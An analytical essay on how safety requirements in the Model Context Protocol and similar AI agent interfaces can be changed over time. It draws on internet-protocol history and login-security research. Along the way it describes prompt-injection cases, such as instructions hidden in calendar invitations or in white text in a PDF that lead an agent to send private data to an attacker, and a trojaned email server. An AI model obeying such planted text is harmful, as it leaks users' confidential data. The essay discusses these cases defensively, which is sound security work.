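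The rule makes requirements that show up in messages harder to add than those that don't. A contributor who wants servers to reject something has to supply a test, while one who wants clients to be careful can supply a sentence explaining why there is no test. The maintainers can hardly demand a message test for client behavior that doesn't show up in the messages, but someone could test the finished app. An auditor, or the operator of a directory of approved apps, could tell the app to delete a file and see whether a confirmation question appears on the screen.

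### The end-to-end argument

In their classic paper *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argue that a communication system cannot fully provide many functions, because completing them requires knowledge that only the applications at the endpoints have. A partial version in the system may still be worth having because it saves time.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer's disk to another's over a network. The network can lose or corrupt packets, but either disk can also fail, either computer can crash, and the software can garble the data while copying it. A network that delivers every packet perfectly prevents only the first kind of error. To be sure the copy is correct, the second computer has to read the file back from its disk and compare its checksum, a short number calculated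 from the contents, with the original's. This check would also catch the network's errors, so a perfect network saves some repeated transfers but doesn't remove the need for the check.

Saltzer, Reed and Clark describe a network that checked data on each link between gateways, which led programmers to assume that transfers were reliable. The checks did not cover data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one gateway had a fault that swapped two bytes there about once per million bytes. The fault corrupted some of an operating system's source files, which passed through the gateway repeatedly, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts.

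Applied to safety rules, the argument suggests that MCP's designers are mostly not to blame for its inability to enforce consent, because no message format can establish that the hiker read "Cancel this booking?" and understood it. Only the app and the hiker can establish that. A gateway can block a tool that a company has banned, which is a useful partial measure, but it cannot distinguish a cancellation the hiker wanted from one the model invented.

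The endpoint also has to judge combinations of tools. The post on annotations describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Text planted in a calendar invitation can then trick the model into sending the private data to an attacker, even though each tool may be harmless alone. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists as a design principle that MCP servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This protects privacy, but it also means that only the host application can notice when an agent has all three abilities.

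The argument weakens when an endpoint can't be trusted. In the file example, both computers are set up to produce an intact copy. Marjory Blumenthal and Clark pointed out in *Rethinking the Design of the Internet* (2001) that people on the internet increasingly deal with endpoints that don't share their aims. In the hut example, the app's developer may prefer fewer interruptions, the server may misdescribe its tools, and a stranger's text may have misled the model. The hiker, who is the final endpoint, may click "accept" out of habit.

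One response is to move a check to the party that would be harmed if it failed. In MCP, for example, the client holds a record of progress while the user answers a question, and the server checks that record for tampering. The server can't check the user's consent this way, because it receives that consent only through the client.

People also disagree about which endpoints to trust. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs start local servers by running whatever command appears in the client's configuration file. An attacker who can change that file can run any program on the computer. One proposed fix was for clients to start only verified servers. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Anthropic replied that MCP's design assumes the configuration is trustworthy, so the host application's developer is responsible for protecting the file.

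Anthropic's position follows the end-to-end argument, since information about who edited the file is available to the host application but not to the protocol. But every developer then has to get the protection right separately, and the least careful will probably leave their users the least protected. Maxim Zavodchik of the security company Akamai made a similar point to SecurityWeek about the July revision, saying that critical security boundaries now depend entirely on how developers implement them.

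A company that can't trust an endpoint to follow a rule needs a control that doesn't depend on the endpoint. For anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data, MCP's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A sandbox with no internet connection stops the leak even if the server's description of the tool is false and the app never asked the user.

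## Whether a safety requirement can be tightened, relaxed or removed later

A company can put an agent in a sandbox without asking anyone else to change anything, but a rule in a shared interface governs messages between two programs, which often belong to different organisations. If only one organisation updates its program, messages can fail. Whether they do depends on which one updated and on whether the new rule forbids or allows something.

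### Which messages fail

Tightening a safety requirement makes some previously valid messages invalid. For example, a new revision of a protocol might require every request to cancel a mountain hut booking to include proof that the user approved it, where the old revision required none. A server on the new revision would then reject cancellations from an app on the old one. An app on the new revision could still cancel bookings on an old server, as long as that server ignores fields it doesn't recognize.

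Relaxing a rule enlarges the set of messages it allows. If a later revision no longer requires the proof, updated apps will stop sending it, and servers that still require it will reject cancellations from those apps.

| Change to the rule | Old sender, new receiver | New sender, old receiver | Who should update first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | Can fail | Works | Senders |
| Relaxed | Works | Can fail | Receivers |
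| Replaced by an incompatible rule | Fails | Fails | Either, if it supports both rules for a while |

When a rule about replies gets stricter, the server should update first, because it is the sender.

Removing a requirement makes more messages valid, such as those sent without proof, but removing a feature makes fewer valid. If the cancellation feature is removed, for example, a server no longer has to understand cancellations.

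MCP's maintainers could require apps to ask the user before a sensitive operation without causing any calls to fail, because the messages don't show whether an app asked. The rules that are easiest to tighten are therefore often the ones that the other side can't enforce.

A default value can sometimes let a rule be tightened without breaking older software. The July 2026 revision requires every MCP reply to state whether it is complete or needs more input. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients must treat a reply from an older server without this field as complete. This is safe because older servers could send only complete replies. Proof of approval has no safe default, because if the hut's server treats missing proof as approval, the rule has no effect, and if it treats missing proof as refusal, every old app stops working.

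### When approval becomes mandatory

Suppose 80% of cancellations come from apps that send the proof and, independently, 50% go to servers that check for it. Suppose also that the proof comes from the hut's own web page, so an app can't invent it.

| | Server checks (50%) | Server doesn't check (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| App sends proof (80%) | 40% protected | 40% unprotected |
| App doesn't send proof (20%) | 10% fail | 10% unprotected |

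A call counts as protected if the server would have rejected it without proof. By that definition, 40% of calls are protected, 10% fail and 50% stay unprotected. For most of the unprotected calls, the user was probably asked for approval, since the app sends proof. But a faulty or hostile app could still make the same cancellation on those servers without proof.

Let p be the share of calls from apps that comply and q the share that go to servers that check. Then

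protected = p × q

failed = (1 − p) × q

unprotected = 1 − q

An operator who turns on the check loses a share 1 − p of calls, here 20%, whatever other operators do. An app that ignores the rule loses a share q of its calls, here 50%, and would lose none if no server checked. So app makers and operators can each wait for the other to act first.

The number of calls that fail during the change depends on when servers start requiring proof. If half the servers require it when only 20% of calls carry it, 10% of calls are protected and 40% fail. If the operators of those servers wait until 99% of calls carry proof, 49.5% are protected and 0.5% fail. Waiting leaves users unprotected in the meantime, and apps may never reach 99% if no server rejects calls without proof.

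Compliance and checking probably go together in practice, because careful companies tend to do both. If every app that omitted the proof called servers that don't check, 50% of calls would be protected and none would fail. If those apps all called servers that do check, 30% would be protected and 20% would fail. Either way, half of calls would be unprotected, and only more checking would reduce that share.

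Attackers can pick a server that doesn't check. But a server that checks protects its own users even if no other server does, so its operator has a reason to start before others do. Owners of DNSSEC names mostly lacked such a reason.

### Checking who sent a login response

MCP's maintainers are tightening one rule in stages. When the hiker signs in to a protected MCP server, a login service asks for approval and then sends the app a short-lived code. The app returns the code to the login service and gets an access token. An app that connects to many MCP servers may use many login services, which an attacker can exploit in a mix-up attack.

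Suppose the hiker starts signing in to a weather server that an attacker controls. The attacker's login service forwards the browser to the bank's real login page, and the hiker approves access there. The bank's login service sends the app a code. The app treats the code as part of the weather server login, so it sends the code to the attacker.

*OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, a March 2022 internet standard by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, specifies a remedy in which the login service puts its own address in a response field called "iss", short for issuer. The app can then see that the code came from the bank when it expected one from the weather server.

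Lauber (2026), in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, proposed bringing this into MCP. Making the field compulsory at once would have broken sign-in wherever the login service didn't send it. Apps must therefore check the field, but login services are only advised to send it. A service that does send it must declare so in a public file, and the app acts on both the declaration and the response:

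| Service declares that it sends the field | Field in the response | What the app does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the expected service and rejects a mismatch |
| Yes | Missing | Rejects the response |
| No | Present | Compares it and rejects a mismatch |
| No | Missing | Proceeds |

The last row keeps old login services working but leaves their users exposed. In the mix-up attack, the app looks up the attacker's declaration, which can be false. The field in the bank's response reveals the attack, but if the bank's service doesn't send that field, the app proceeds and the attacker gets the code. The protection is weakest where a valuable login service has ignored the advice to send the field.

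The third row departs from the internet standard, which suggests that apps discard a response with the field if the service hasn't declared it. Lauber explains that services often start sending the field before they update their declaration, so discarding those responses would block genuine logins without improving security.

The first stage still broke some software. If a login service already declared the field but an app's code didn't pass it to the SDK, the updated SDK rejected the login until the developer fixed the code. Lauber expected SDKs to add the field as an optional argument so that existing programs would at least compile.

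The Model Context Protocol specification says a future revision is expected to make the field compulsory for login services, but it gives no date and leaves the upgrade details to that revision. The protocol's post on the release candidate adds that clients will then be expected to reject responses without the field. This is the right order because it gives login services time to adopt the field before clients require it.

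The July revision came four months after Lauber's proposal, but the maintainers still have to take the step that can cut off people's access. They will have better evidence than usual for that step, because anyone can count the public declarations. Their main difficulty may be that a login service can belong to a separate company that doesn't follow MCP's development.

### A limit that almost nobody had exceeded

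The July revision also limits when a server may ask the user a question. The earlier rules said such questions should relate to a request from the client, but they also allowed an optional open connection on which a server could send unrelated ones. A hiker who had not asked the app to do anything could have been asked to confirm something, with no context for deciding whether to agree.

Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* turned the recommendation into a requirement. Its author searched GitHub for software the change would break and found one program, which the author had written to try out a contrived case. In the terms of the worked example, p was almost 100% before anyone enforced the rule. The search couldn't cover private code, but the change would have been easy even if a few programs had been missed.

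The proposal's author rejected three alternatives. Discouraging unprompted questions without forbidding them, or leaving the rules as they were, would have forced designers of future connection methods to keep supporting a pattern that nobody used. The third alternative was an optional setting for servers that wanted the old behaviour, but no known server needed it.

The maintainers then built the limit into the message format, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the old method no longer works. Another Model Context Protocol proposal justifies this change by noting that many remote servers barely used such questions or couldn't use them at all.

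The stricter rule applies only to connections that use the new revision, so developers can keep the old rules by staying on an old one. The Python SDK has a "legacy" mode that, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, reproduces the earlier behaviour exactly.

### The dispute over launching local servers

The rule that OX Security proposed in April 2026 would have been strict from the start. A client would have launched a local MCP server only if its publisher had supplied a verified manifest, a file describing the server, and no existing server had one in the required form. Bucknall and colleagues point out that enforcing the rule would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish manifests and client makers to check them, and coordinating the two groups takes more effort as the number of servers grows.

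Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX Security's claim that MCP's design exposed more than 200 open-source projects and up to 200,000 installations. OX Security says Anthropic declined to change the protocol and left protection to developers.

MCP's security policy follows Anthropic's reasoning. The Model Context Protocol page on security reports says that a user who runs a malicious local server has already given it the power to run code, and that the SDK's local connection "is not a sandbox". Anthropic and the project objected to the proposal on principle, so the dispute is weak evidence that compatibility prevents fixes to MCP. Anyone who accepted OX Security's view would still have faced the burden that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

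They could have reduced it by working in stages, as Lauber did. Clients could check a manifest where there is one, warn the user where there isn't, and refuse to launch unverified servers only after most authors had published manifests. A company can also do part of this alone. Because the client starts the local server, the company can have its own client launch only servers from an approved list, and nobody outside the company has to change anything.

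### Replacing client registration while keeping the old method

Before an app can send the hiker to a login service, it needs an identity there and a return address where the service will send the code. In March 2025, MCP first handled this with Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an app register itself on first contact. This suits a protocol with many apps and many servers, because nobody has to arrange each pairing in advance.

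It also lets an attacker register. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that offered this kind of registration and found flaws in how 115 of them (96.6%) handled it. On 114 servers, anyone could register any return address without proving who they were. An attacker could register their own address, send the hiker a link to the genuine login page, and receive the code when the hiker approved. Twelve servers accepted the name of an app that had never registered.

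The 96.6% figure describes only the 119 MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, not MCP servers in general. They began with 7,973 live servers, of which 2,428 used the OAuth login standard, and 1,118 of those appeared to offer self-registration. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't sign in to, including 316 behind strict company controls, which may well be better protected. But 3,233 of the original 7,973 had no login at all, so the flawed servers were not the least protected.

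The replacement is a Client ID Metadata Document, a file with the app's name and return addresses that its maker publishes at a web address. That web address serves as the app's identity. An attacker can't add a return address to the file without control of the maker's website. The November 2025 revision of Model Context Protocol adopted a proposal that recommended the new method and made the old one optional. The July revision deprecated the old method. The release announcement says a future version will remove it, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives the earliest removal as the first revision on or after 28 July 2027.

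In the meantime, clients are supposed to use the old method only as a fallback. The Model Context Protocol page on registration tells them to try an existing arrangement first, then the metadata document, then Dynamic Client Registration, and to ask the user to enter the details if none of these is available. This order helps newer apps and login services settle on the better method, but it does little against the attack that Zhou and colleagues describe, because the attacker registers directly with the login service, whatever method the hiker's app prefers. The danger lasts until the service stops accepting open registration or limits the return addresses it accepts.

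Operators can restrict return addresses now, without waiting for MCP's maintainers. Zhou and colleagues suggest allowing only listed address patterns and limiting how often anyone can register. Seven of the nine vulnerability identifiers the researchers obtained were for unrestricted return addresses, so part of the problem is that operators adopted the easiest setup that worked.

### Downgrade

A fallback keeps old software working, but an attacker can also force a downgrade to it, as the POODLE attack on browsers did. The login services that Zhou and colleagues tested have this problem too.

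MCP requires apps to protect the login code with a method called PKCE. The app creates a random secret and sends a scrambled form of it with the login request. It must then present the original secret to exchange the code for a token, so a stolen code is useless on its own. But 81 of the 119 servers accepted a login request without the scrambled secret, or with an unscrambled one. An attacker can therefore write a login link that leaves the secret out. If the service also sends codes to an address the attacker chooses, as 15 of the servers did in the simplest test of this, the attacker can take over the account. Requiring apps to use PKCE does little to prevent this unless servers enforce it, because the attacker never uses the app.

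Weak encryption options remained available long after the United States relaxed the export rules that had led software makers to include them. In the 1990s, those rules restricted the sale of strong encryption abroad, partly so that intelligence agencies could still read foreign communications. Browsers and web servers therefore supported weak "export" options, which used 512-bit keys to set up a connection. The government had mostly lifted the restrictions by 2000, and the 2006 standard for TLS 1.1 prohibited the export options in that version. Many servers still accepted them in 2015 because they still supported older versions.

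In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the network changed the browser's opening message to ask for export encryption, and a server that still supported it sent a 512-bit key. Several major browsers and security libraries had a bug that made them accept the short key even though they hadn't asked for one. Breaking such a key took hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same key for a long time, so an attacker could break it once and attack many visitors.

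TLS ends its opening exchange with a check that nobody altered the messages, but that check depended on the keys the attacker had broken, so the attacker could forge it. A related attack called Logjam, published two months later, worked on a different method of agreeing on keys and didn't require a bug in the browser. The server's signature covered the short key but not the choice of encryption option, so the browser couldn't detect that the server had received a request for export encryption.

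The export options lasted because they caused no visible trouble, and removing them might have cut off an old browser abroad. After the attacks became public, companies that had ignored the options for years removed them quickly, which was easy because almost no honest visitor still needed them. Some browsers also started to reject other short keys and could no longer connect to sites and devices that supported nothing better, as happens to new receivers when a rule gets stricter.

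The export rules were meant to protect national security, but they left a weakness that other attackers could use after the rules ended. A safety requirement could also become a weakness if, for example, MCP required one method for proving a user's approval and somebody later learned to forge that proof. Servers that accepted both the old proof and its replacement would still be open to the forgery.

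### Retiring TLS 1.0 and 1.1

The reliable way to prevent a downgrade is to stop accepting the weak option. Engineers also tried a milder fix for TLS. When a browser retried a failed connection with an older version, it marked the retry. A server that supported a newer version then refused the connection, since an attacker had probably caused the failure. This worked only if the server recognised the marker, and it did not protect users when their browser or the server supported only the older version.

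The IETF formally retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021 with RFC 8996. Programs must never use either version and must refuse any attempt to negotiate them. TLS 1.0 was 22 years old by then, and TLS 1.2 had been available for 13 years. RFC 8996 also made the retry marker obsolete, because the old versions were no longer allowed.

Most of the enforcement had already happened. The payment card industry told companies to stop relying on early TLS by June 2016, then postponed the date by two years. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in early 2020. Mozilla did so in March 2020, then briefly restored them because some government sites with pandemic information still needed them. The browser makers could set a common date because by 2018 the old versions carried only about 1% or less of browser connections.

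RFC 8996, the IETF's rule against TLS 1.0, mostly confirmed what browser makers had already done. It still mattered for other software, because a program that accepts TLS 1.0 now breaks an explicit rule. The Model Context Protocol's policy for retiring features cites RFC 8996 as a precedent. The policy sets a minimum notice of ninety days for a feature under attack, much less than TLS users had. A server on an old revision could still accept the feature after that, as servers continued to accept export encryption.

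### Relaxing a rule, and removing Sampling

The July revision also relaxed some rules. Developers of MCP tools can now describe their inputs with a much wider range of expressions, such as a choice between alternative forms. Servers send these descriptions to clients, so a client that knows only the simpler form may misread or reject them. The change also created a new risk, because descriptions can now refer to other files or nest very deeply. The maintainers therefore forbade clients to fetch outside files automatically and recommended limits on nesting depth and checking time.

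Sampling, the feature that lets a server ask the client's model for an answer, is a harder case because it includes its own safety advice. Suppose the hut's server wants a summary of a long weather warning. It sends a prompt to the hiking app, which passes it to the app's model and returns the result. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* recommends that a person always be able to refuse such a request, and that the app let the user read and edit the prompt and review the model's answer before the server gets it. If the maintainers remove Sampling, this advice will disappear from the specification too.

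Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, explains the decision to retire Sampling. Few clients support it, and it is complex to build because it involves human approval, choosing a model and handling security. Servers that need a model can call a supplier's API directly. Van Gent doesn't name a replacement for the human approval. If the hut's server calls a model itself, the hiker sees neither the prompt nor the answer.

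Removing Sampling ends the review, but it also removes the main reason for it. Sampling let an outside server put text into the user's own model, which could be a route for manipulating the model or extracting private data. Van Gent calls Sampling the most security-sensitive of the three retired features. The review never covered everything that servers did with a user's data, because a server could always call its own model without telling anyone. The specification still separately advises letting users refuse tool calls.

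Users do lose the ability to see the server's prompts, in the few apps that offered it. Someone whose data goes to the hut's server could have seen in a Sampling request what the server planned to ask a model about that data. Replacing this would require a new rule that servers disclose their use of models, and the app couldn't tell from the messages whether a server had complied.

Roots, which Van Gent deprecated at the same time, lets an app tell a server which folders to work in. Servers never had to stay within those folders, so a developer who relied on Roots for safety already needed another way to restrict the server. Sampling and Roots both still work, and Model Context Protocol lists no feature as removed under the policy so far. Python hides its usual deprecation warnings in most code, so the Python SDK's maintainers chose a kind of warning that developers see by default.

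### When a law refers to a dated standard

The EU's AI Act shows how a law can slow changes to the parts of an interface that it refers to. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

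The Commission's published reference to a standard normally names a particular edition. If standards bodies tighten a rule on human oversight in a new edition, a company that follows the old edition keeps its legal presumption of conformity until the Commission withdraws the old reference. If the new edition relaxes the rule, a company that switches immediately may lose the presumption until the Commission publishes the new reference. This procedure delays both tightening and relaxing a rule, on top of the time companies need to update their software.

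Naming a specific edition in law prevents private standards bodies from changing companies' legal position without a public authority's agreement, as they could if the law automatically accepted the newest edition. It can also speed up the last part of a transition, because companies face a deadline with legal consequences once the Commission sets a date for withdrawing the reference to an old edition. MCP's maintainers can't impose such a deadline.

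The Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, originally due to apply in August 2026, largely because companies did not have the standards they needed to comply.

The requested standards cover subjects such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, not the format of MCP messages. MCP's maintainers could therefore change how an app reports a user's approval without waiting for the Commission. The standards could still slow change indirectly, if a company had documented its compliance for one MCP revision and had to redo the paperwork to adopt the next. A law or government contract that named an MCP revision by its date would slow change further. MCP's maintainers can remove a deprecated feature after twelve months, and legislators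 may well need longer than that to update the reference.

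## The argument for fixing safety requirements early

A law that refers to one dated revision of MCP could keep an old safety rule in force long after the maintainers have replaced it. That is one reason to get safety rules right before people build laws, products and devices around them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that if designers neglect security while an agent protocol is young, the protocol builds up a "security deficit" that becomes harder to repair as adoption grows. They expect securing agent protocols to be at least as hard as the long struggle to secure the internet's protocols. MCP is also spreading much faster than the internet did. It had about 70,000 potential servers some 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts.

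Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, worry about robots, vehicles, drones and medical devices, which can stay in service for decades while AI models and their tools change within days or weeks. They warn of "agentic ossification", in which the ways agents identify themselves, communicate and stay safe become locked into one company's products, or into standards adopted before people understood the consequences. One of their examples is an insulin pump that uses an AI model to predict a patient's response and adjust the dose. A better model may come out every few months, but changing how the pump and the model exchange data could mean certifying the device again.

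Turning these warnings into a case for settling particular safety rules now takes four premises:

1. Access to AI models and agents is converging on a few shared interfaces.
2. Changing a shared interface costs more as more people adopt it.
3. Some safety rules work only if they are in the shared interface.
4. Designers already know enough to choose those rules.

If all four are true, designers should write the rules in now. Neither paper goes quite that far. Bucknall and colleagues point out that many of the security problems of AI agents still lack robust solutions, and Morabito and Tatipamula warn that a badly timed standard can do as much damage as a proprietary one.

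### Are agents converging on a few interfaces?

In 2025, *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues) described growing fragmentation, with leading companies duplicating one another's work and building incompatible designs. The field has narrowed since then, and A2A and MCP are now both under the Agentic AI Foundation. In October 2026, as Willison noted, Anthropic also gave the foundation Agent Skills, a format for folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can read.

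But an agent may not need a tool protocol. In December 2025 Willison, a programmer who writes widely about language models, suggested that MCP might be a one-year wonder, because an agent that can run commands in a terminal can do anything a person can do there. If the hiking app's agent had a terminal, it could fetch the forecast with a one-line command to the weather service's own API. The request wouldn't go through MCP, so MCP's rules wouldn't apply to it.

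Using the terminal can also take fewer tokens than using MCP, whose tool descriptions take up part of the text a model can hold at once. Willison cites Geoffrey Huntley's 2025 estimate that GitHub's MCP server used about 55,000 of the roughly 176,000 tokens available to a coding agent. GitHub's command-line tool uses almost none, because models can already use it without a description.

Willison has since partly changed his mind. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026), he wrote that giving an agent a terminal with internet access is very risky, while MCP tools are easier to audit and control. In September he still saw almost no reason for full terminal agents to use MCP. For more cautious setups, he wrote that MCP makes it easier to limit which outside services an agent can reach, keep passwords and keys away from it, let users connect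 services themselves, and keep good logs. Most of these are safety features, so developers who care about safety have a reason to stay with the shared interface.

Convergence is therefore well advanced for chat apps and company systems, but weaker for coding agents. Because of this gap, a new rule could push work onto a less controlled route. If MCP required confirmation for every tool call, for example, some developers would probably give their agents a terminal instead. MCP's maintainers can't prevent that, but whoever runs the agent can, by withholding the terminal or its internet connection.

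### Does change get costlier with adoption?

The worked example of 1,000 developers showed why moving alone gets harder as an interface spreads, and IPv6 and HTTPS fit the pattern. The July 2026 revision of MCP spread quickly despite MCP's wide adoption, but operators benefited from moving and old clients kept working. So adoption adds much more difficulty to changes that everyone must make together than to changes that people can make one at a time.

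Fast growth can even help a new rule spread. Suppose the number of MCP servers doubles every year, and every new server follows the current rules because its SDK applies them by default. After three years, seven servers in eight would follow a rule added today, even if nobody updated the old servers. This holds only for rules that an SDK can apply without the developer's help, and somebody would still have to decide when to refuse the remaining eighth.

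The programmer Steve Krouse, whom Willison quotes, argued in November 2025 that MCP servers can change freely. When an API changes, an ordinary program breaks until its developer fixes it, but a model reads a server's tool descriptions afresh each time and can adapt to the new version. He is largely right about tool names and descriptions. However, ordinary code, not the model, reads the messages that carry them. If a server renamed "tools/call", the hiking app would fail before its model saw anything. The freedom Krouse describes also helps attackers, because a tool may change what it does after a user has approved it.

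### What an AI-written migration cost

AI coding agents could weaken the premise further by doing the rewriting. Apify, a web automation company, described in detail how it moved its MCP server to the July revision. Coding agents wrote practically every line, but the work still took a few weeks of preparatory rewriting and then a two-week push.

The team merged neither of the agents' first two prototypes. One duplicated hundreds of lines of code for each revision, and the other made the new code depend on the old session server. The team then had the agents separate the shared parts of the server from the parts specific to each revision, so that they could add the new revision without disturbing the old one. The engineers themselves worked on designs and reviewed code, mostly making the agents' changes smaller.

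Much of the work went into proving that existing clients would still function. An agent wrote about 70 tests that recorded the server's behavior, including its quirks. The team also compared old and new builds byte for byte and sent about 280 test requests to the old path. MCP's official conformance suite then caught a mistake that Apify's own tests had missed. A server has to answer certain messages before it checks the client's login, but Apify's first version checked the login first.

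Most migrations should be easier than Apify's. Apify had built its server on the low-level parts of the SDK, and it had to retire a tool that changed the list of available tools in the middle of a session. Apify cites a survey by the people who proposed dropping sessions, which found that 90% of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers never referred to a session ID. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example of a migration, the session-handling code disappears and the SDK handles old clients automatically.

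Faster coding didn't get Apify's clients to switch to the new revision, though. Three weeks after its release, about one client in eight used it, up from 1% a week earlier. Apify still runs its session databases for the rest, which is upkeep the new revision was meant to remove.

Willison's experience is also encouraging. In the week of the release, he built three MCP programs with help from agents, including one he had tried to build about three times before. He gives much of the credit to the simpler specification, but it's hard to separate its effect from that of the agents. In his review of 2025, he found coding agents remarkably effective when they had existing tests to work against, and he advised anyone introducing a protocol to publish a test suite. If he is right, a new safety rule with a test will be easier to adopt than one written only in English.

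This evidence comes from companies and programmers who actively maintain their software and stood to gain from the change. A coding agent could rewrite an insulin pump's software quickly, but it couldn't certify the pump, and there may be nobody left to install the update. Morabito and Tatipamula describe many internet-connected devices whose certificates expired and whose owners abandoned them in place. For machines like these, the premise that change gets harder over time still largely holds.

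### Which rules need the shared interface

Many of the worst failures of AI agents happen inside the model or the application, where a better message format would do little good. One case Willison collects is an attack on the note-taking software Notion, which Abi Raghuram reported in September 2025. An attacker hid white text on a white background in a PDF. When a user asked Notion's agent to summarize the file, the agent read hidden instructions to collect confidential client data, put it into a web address and pass that address to its search tool. The attacker would then have received the data. Notion could block this particular leak on its own by no longer letting its search tool accept web addresses.

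A second case involved an MCP server, but MCP's rules would still have helped little. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that earned trust over 15 versions before its author secretly made it copy emails to an outside address. A client sending an email through it would presumably have received the usual confirmation. Reviewing the source code might have caught the change, but the official MCP registry has left code scanning to a later version.

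Bucknall and colleagues accept much of this. They compare the manipulation of agents to phishing, which exploits a person rather than the email protocol. People's susceptibility to scams changes slowly, while companies replace models every few months. The weaknesses that a protocol has to guard against therefore keep changing, but an improvement in the next model can also reach every user without a protocol revision. Bucknall and colleagues still consider proof of identity, authorization and verification essential to MCP, though unlikely to be enough.

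The rules that need a shared interface are those that require programs from different organisations to cooperate. For example, the check on who sent a login response works only if the login service adds its address and the app reads it. Programs also need a shared way to identify each other. If a drone from one manufacturer has to work with a robot from another at a wildfire, each must recognise the other's credentials. Even these rules don't have to be in the AI protocol itself. MCP took most of its login rules from OAuth, which other software already used.

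Some measures fall in between. The engineer Tim Kellogg proposed marking each tool red if it exposes an agent to text from strangers, and blue if it can do something critical, so that an application can avoid mixing the two. A shared field for the color would save companies from each labelling the same tools. Kellogg labelled about 200 tools himself with a model's help, so a company can also start alone. Doing its own labelling may be safer, because a hostile server could give its tools the wrong color.

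The premise therefore holds for a few requirements, namely identity, permission, evidence of approval and perhaps the tracing of harmful actions. How well designers understand these requirements determines whether they should fix them now.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, engineers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. By the time everyone could see the pollution, the car was hard to change.

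A later article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, attributes the loss of control to the constituencies that grow up around a technology and want it to continue. This fits MCP only partly, because many of the companies that had built on it by 2026 wanted sessions removed. Constituencies obstruct changes that hurt them, so resistance should be stronger to a rule that costs these companies money.

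If Collingridge is right, the argument for fixing requirements early fails at its last premise, because designers know least about which rules to write when rules are easy to write. MCP's maintainers had this problem with Dynamic Client Registration, their first method for apps to identify themselves to login services. On 8 November 2025 the engineer Kenton Varda, quoted by Willison, wrote that it "may actually be the most important unlock in the whole spec". That month's revision of the spec recommended a different method.

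Varda was right that apps needed a way to reach login services without prior arrangement, and the replacement also provides one. The maintainers understood the problem early but chose a poor method. If they had made that method permanently mandatory, they would have locked in the flaws that Zhou and colleagues later found.

Older agent standards show that designers can also fail to foresee a requirement. KQML and FIPA-ACL, which predate language models, gave precise meanings to messages such as "request" and "inform". According to Du and colleagues, they had no verifiable identity that would work across the internet, and they remained largely research prototypes. Identity is now widely considered one of the most important requirements.

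But designers are rarely as ignorant as the dilemma implies. Croy (1996) argues in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that people can usually predict a technology's effects to some degree, and can do so better when they have experience with similar ones. For example, people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the car in 1908 because they already knew about cars. In agent protocols, experience helps with stolen passwords, forged identities and misdirected login codes. Engineers have studied these problems for many years, and the remedy for mix-up attacks has been an internet standard since 2022. Experience helps less with text that hijacks a model. Companies have known about it for years and still have no reliable cure, so a defense made compulsory today might well be the wrong one.

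### How sure designers need to be

Uncertainty alone is not a reason to wait. Suppose adding a safety rule takes 1 unit of effort now or 10 in three years, and users suffer harm equivalent to 5 units until a working rule is in place. A wrong rule added today would protect nobody, and replacing it would take 20 units because people must first undo it. Suppose also that designers will know the right rule in three years.

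Waiting costs 10 + 5 = 15. Acting now costs 1 if the choice is right and 1 + 20 + 5 = 26 if it is wrong. If r is the chance that today's choice is right, acting now is cheaper on average when

1 + 25 × (1 − r) < 15

which means r has to be more than 0.44. Designers could be more likely wrong than right and still do better by acting. If replacing a wrong rule cost 50 instead of 20, they would need to be about 75% sure. The numbers are invented, but they show that the decision turns on how much it costs to undo a mistake, and designers can influence that cost.

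### Fixing the means of change

Designers could therefore settle early how the interface will change, and leave most of the rules open. Collingridge favoured something similar. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite his dilemma but pay much less attention to his ways of easing it, which include keeping options open, managing entrenchment and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Above all, he wanted decisions to be "corrigible". As Croy quotes him, a decision is corrigible if a mistake does little damage, and people can discover the mistake and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. Morabito and Tatipamula take a similar position. They want standards early, but only for stable basic parts that let models, tools and hardware change separately.

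Version negotiation, extension points in regular use, expiry dates for old methods, and conformance tests would do the most to keep an AI interface easy to change.

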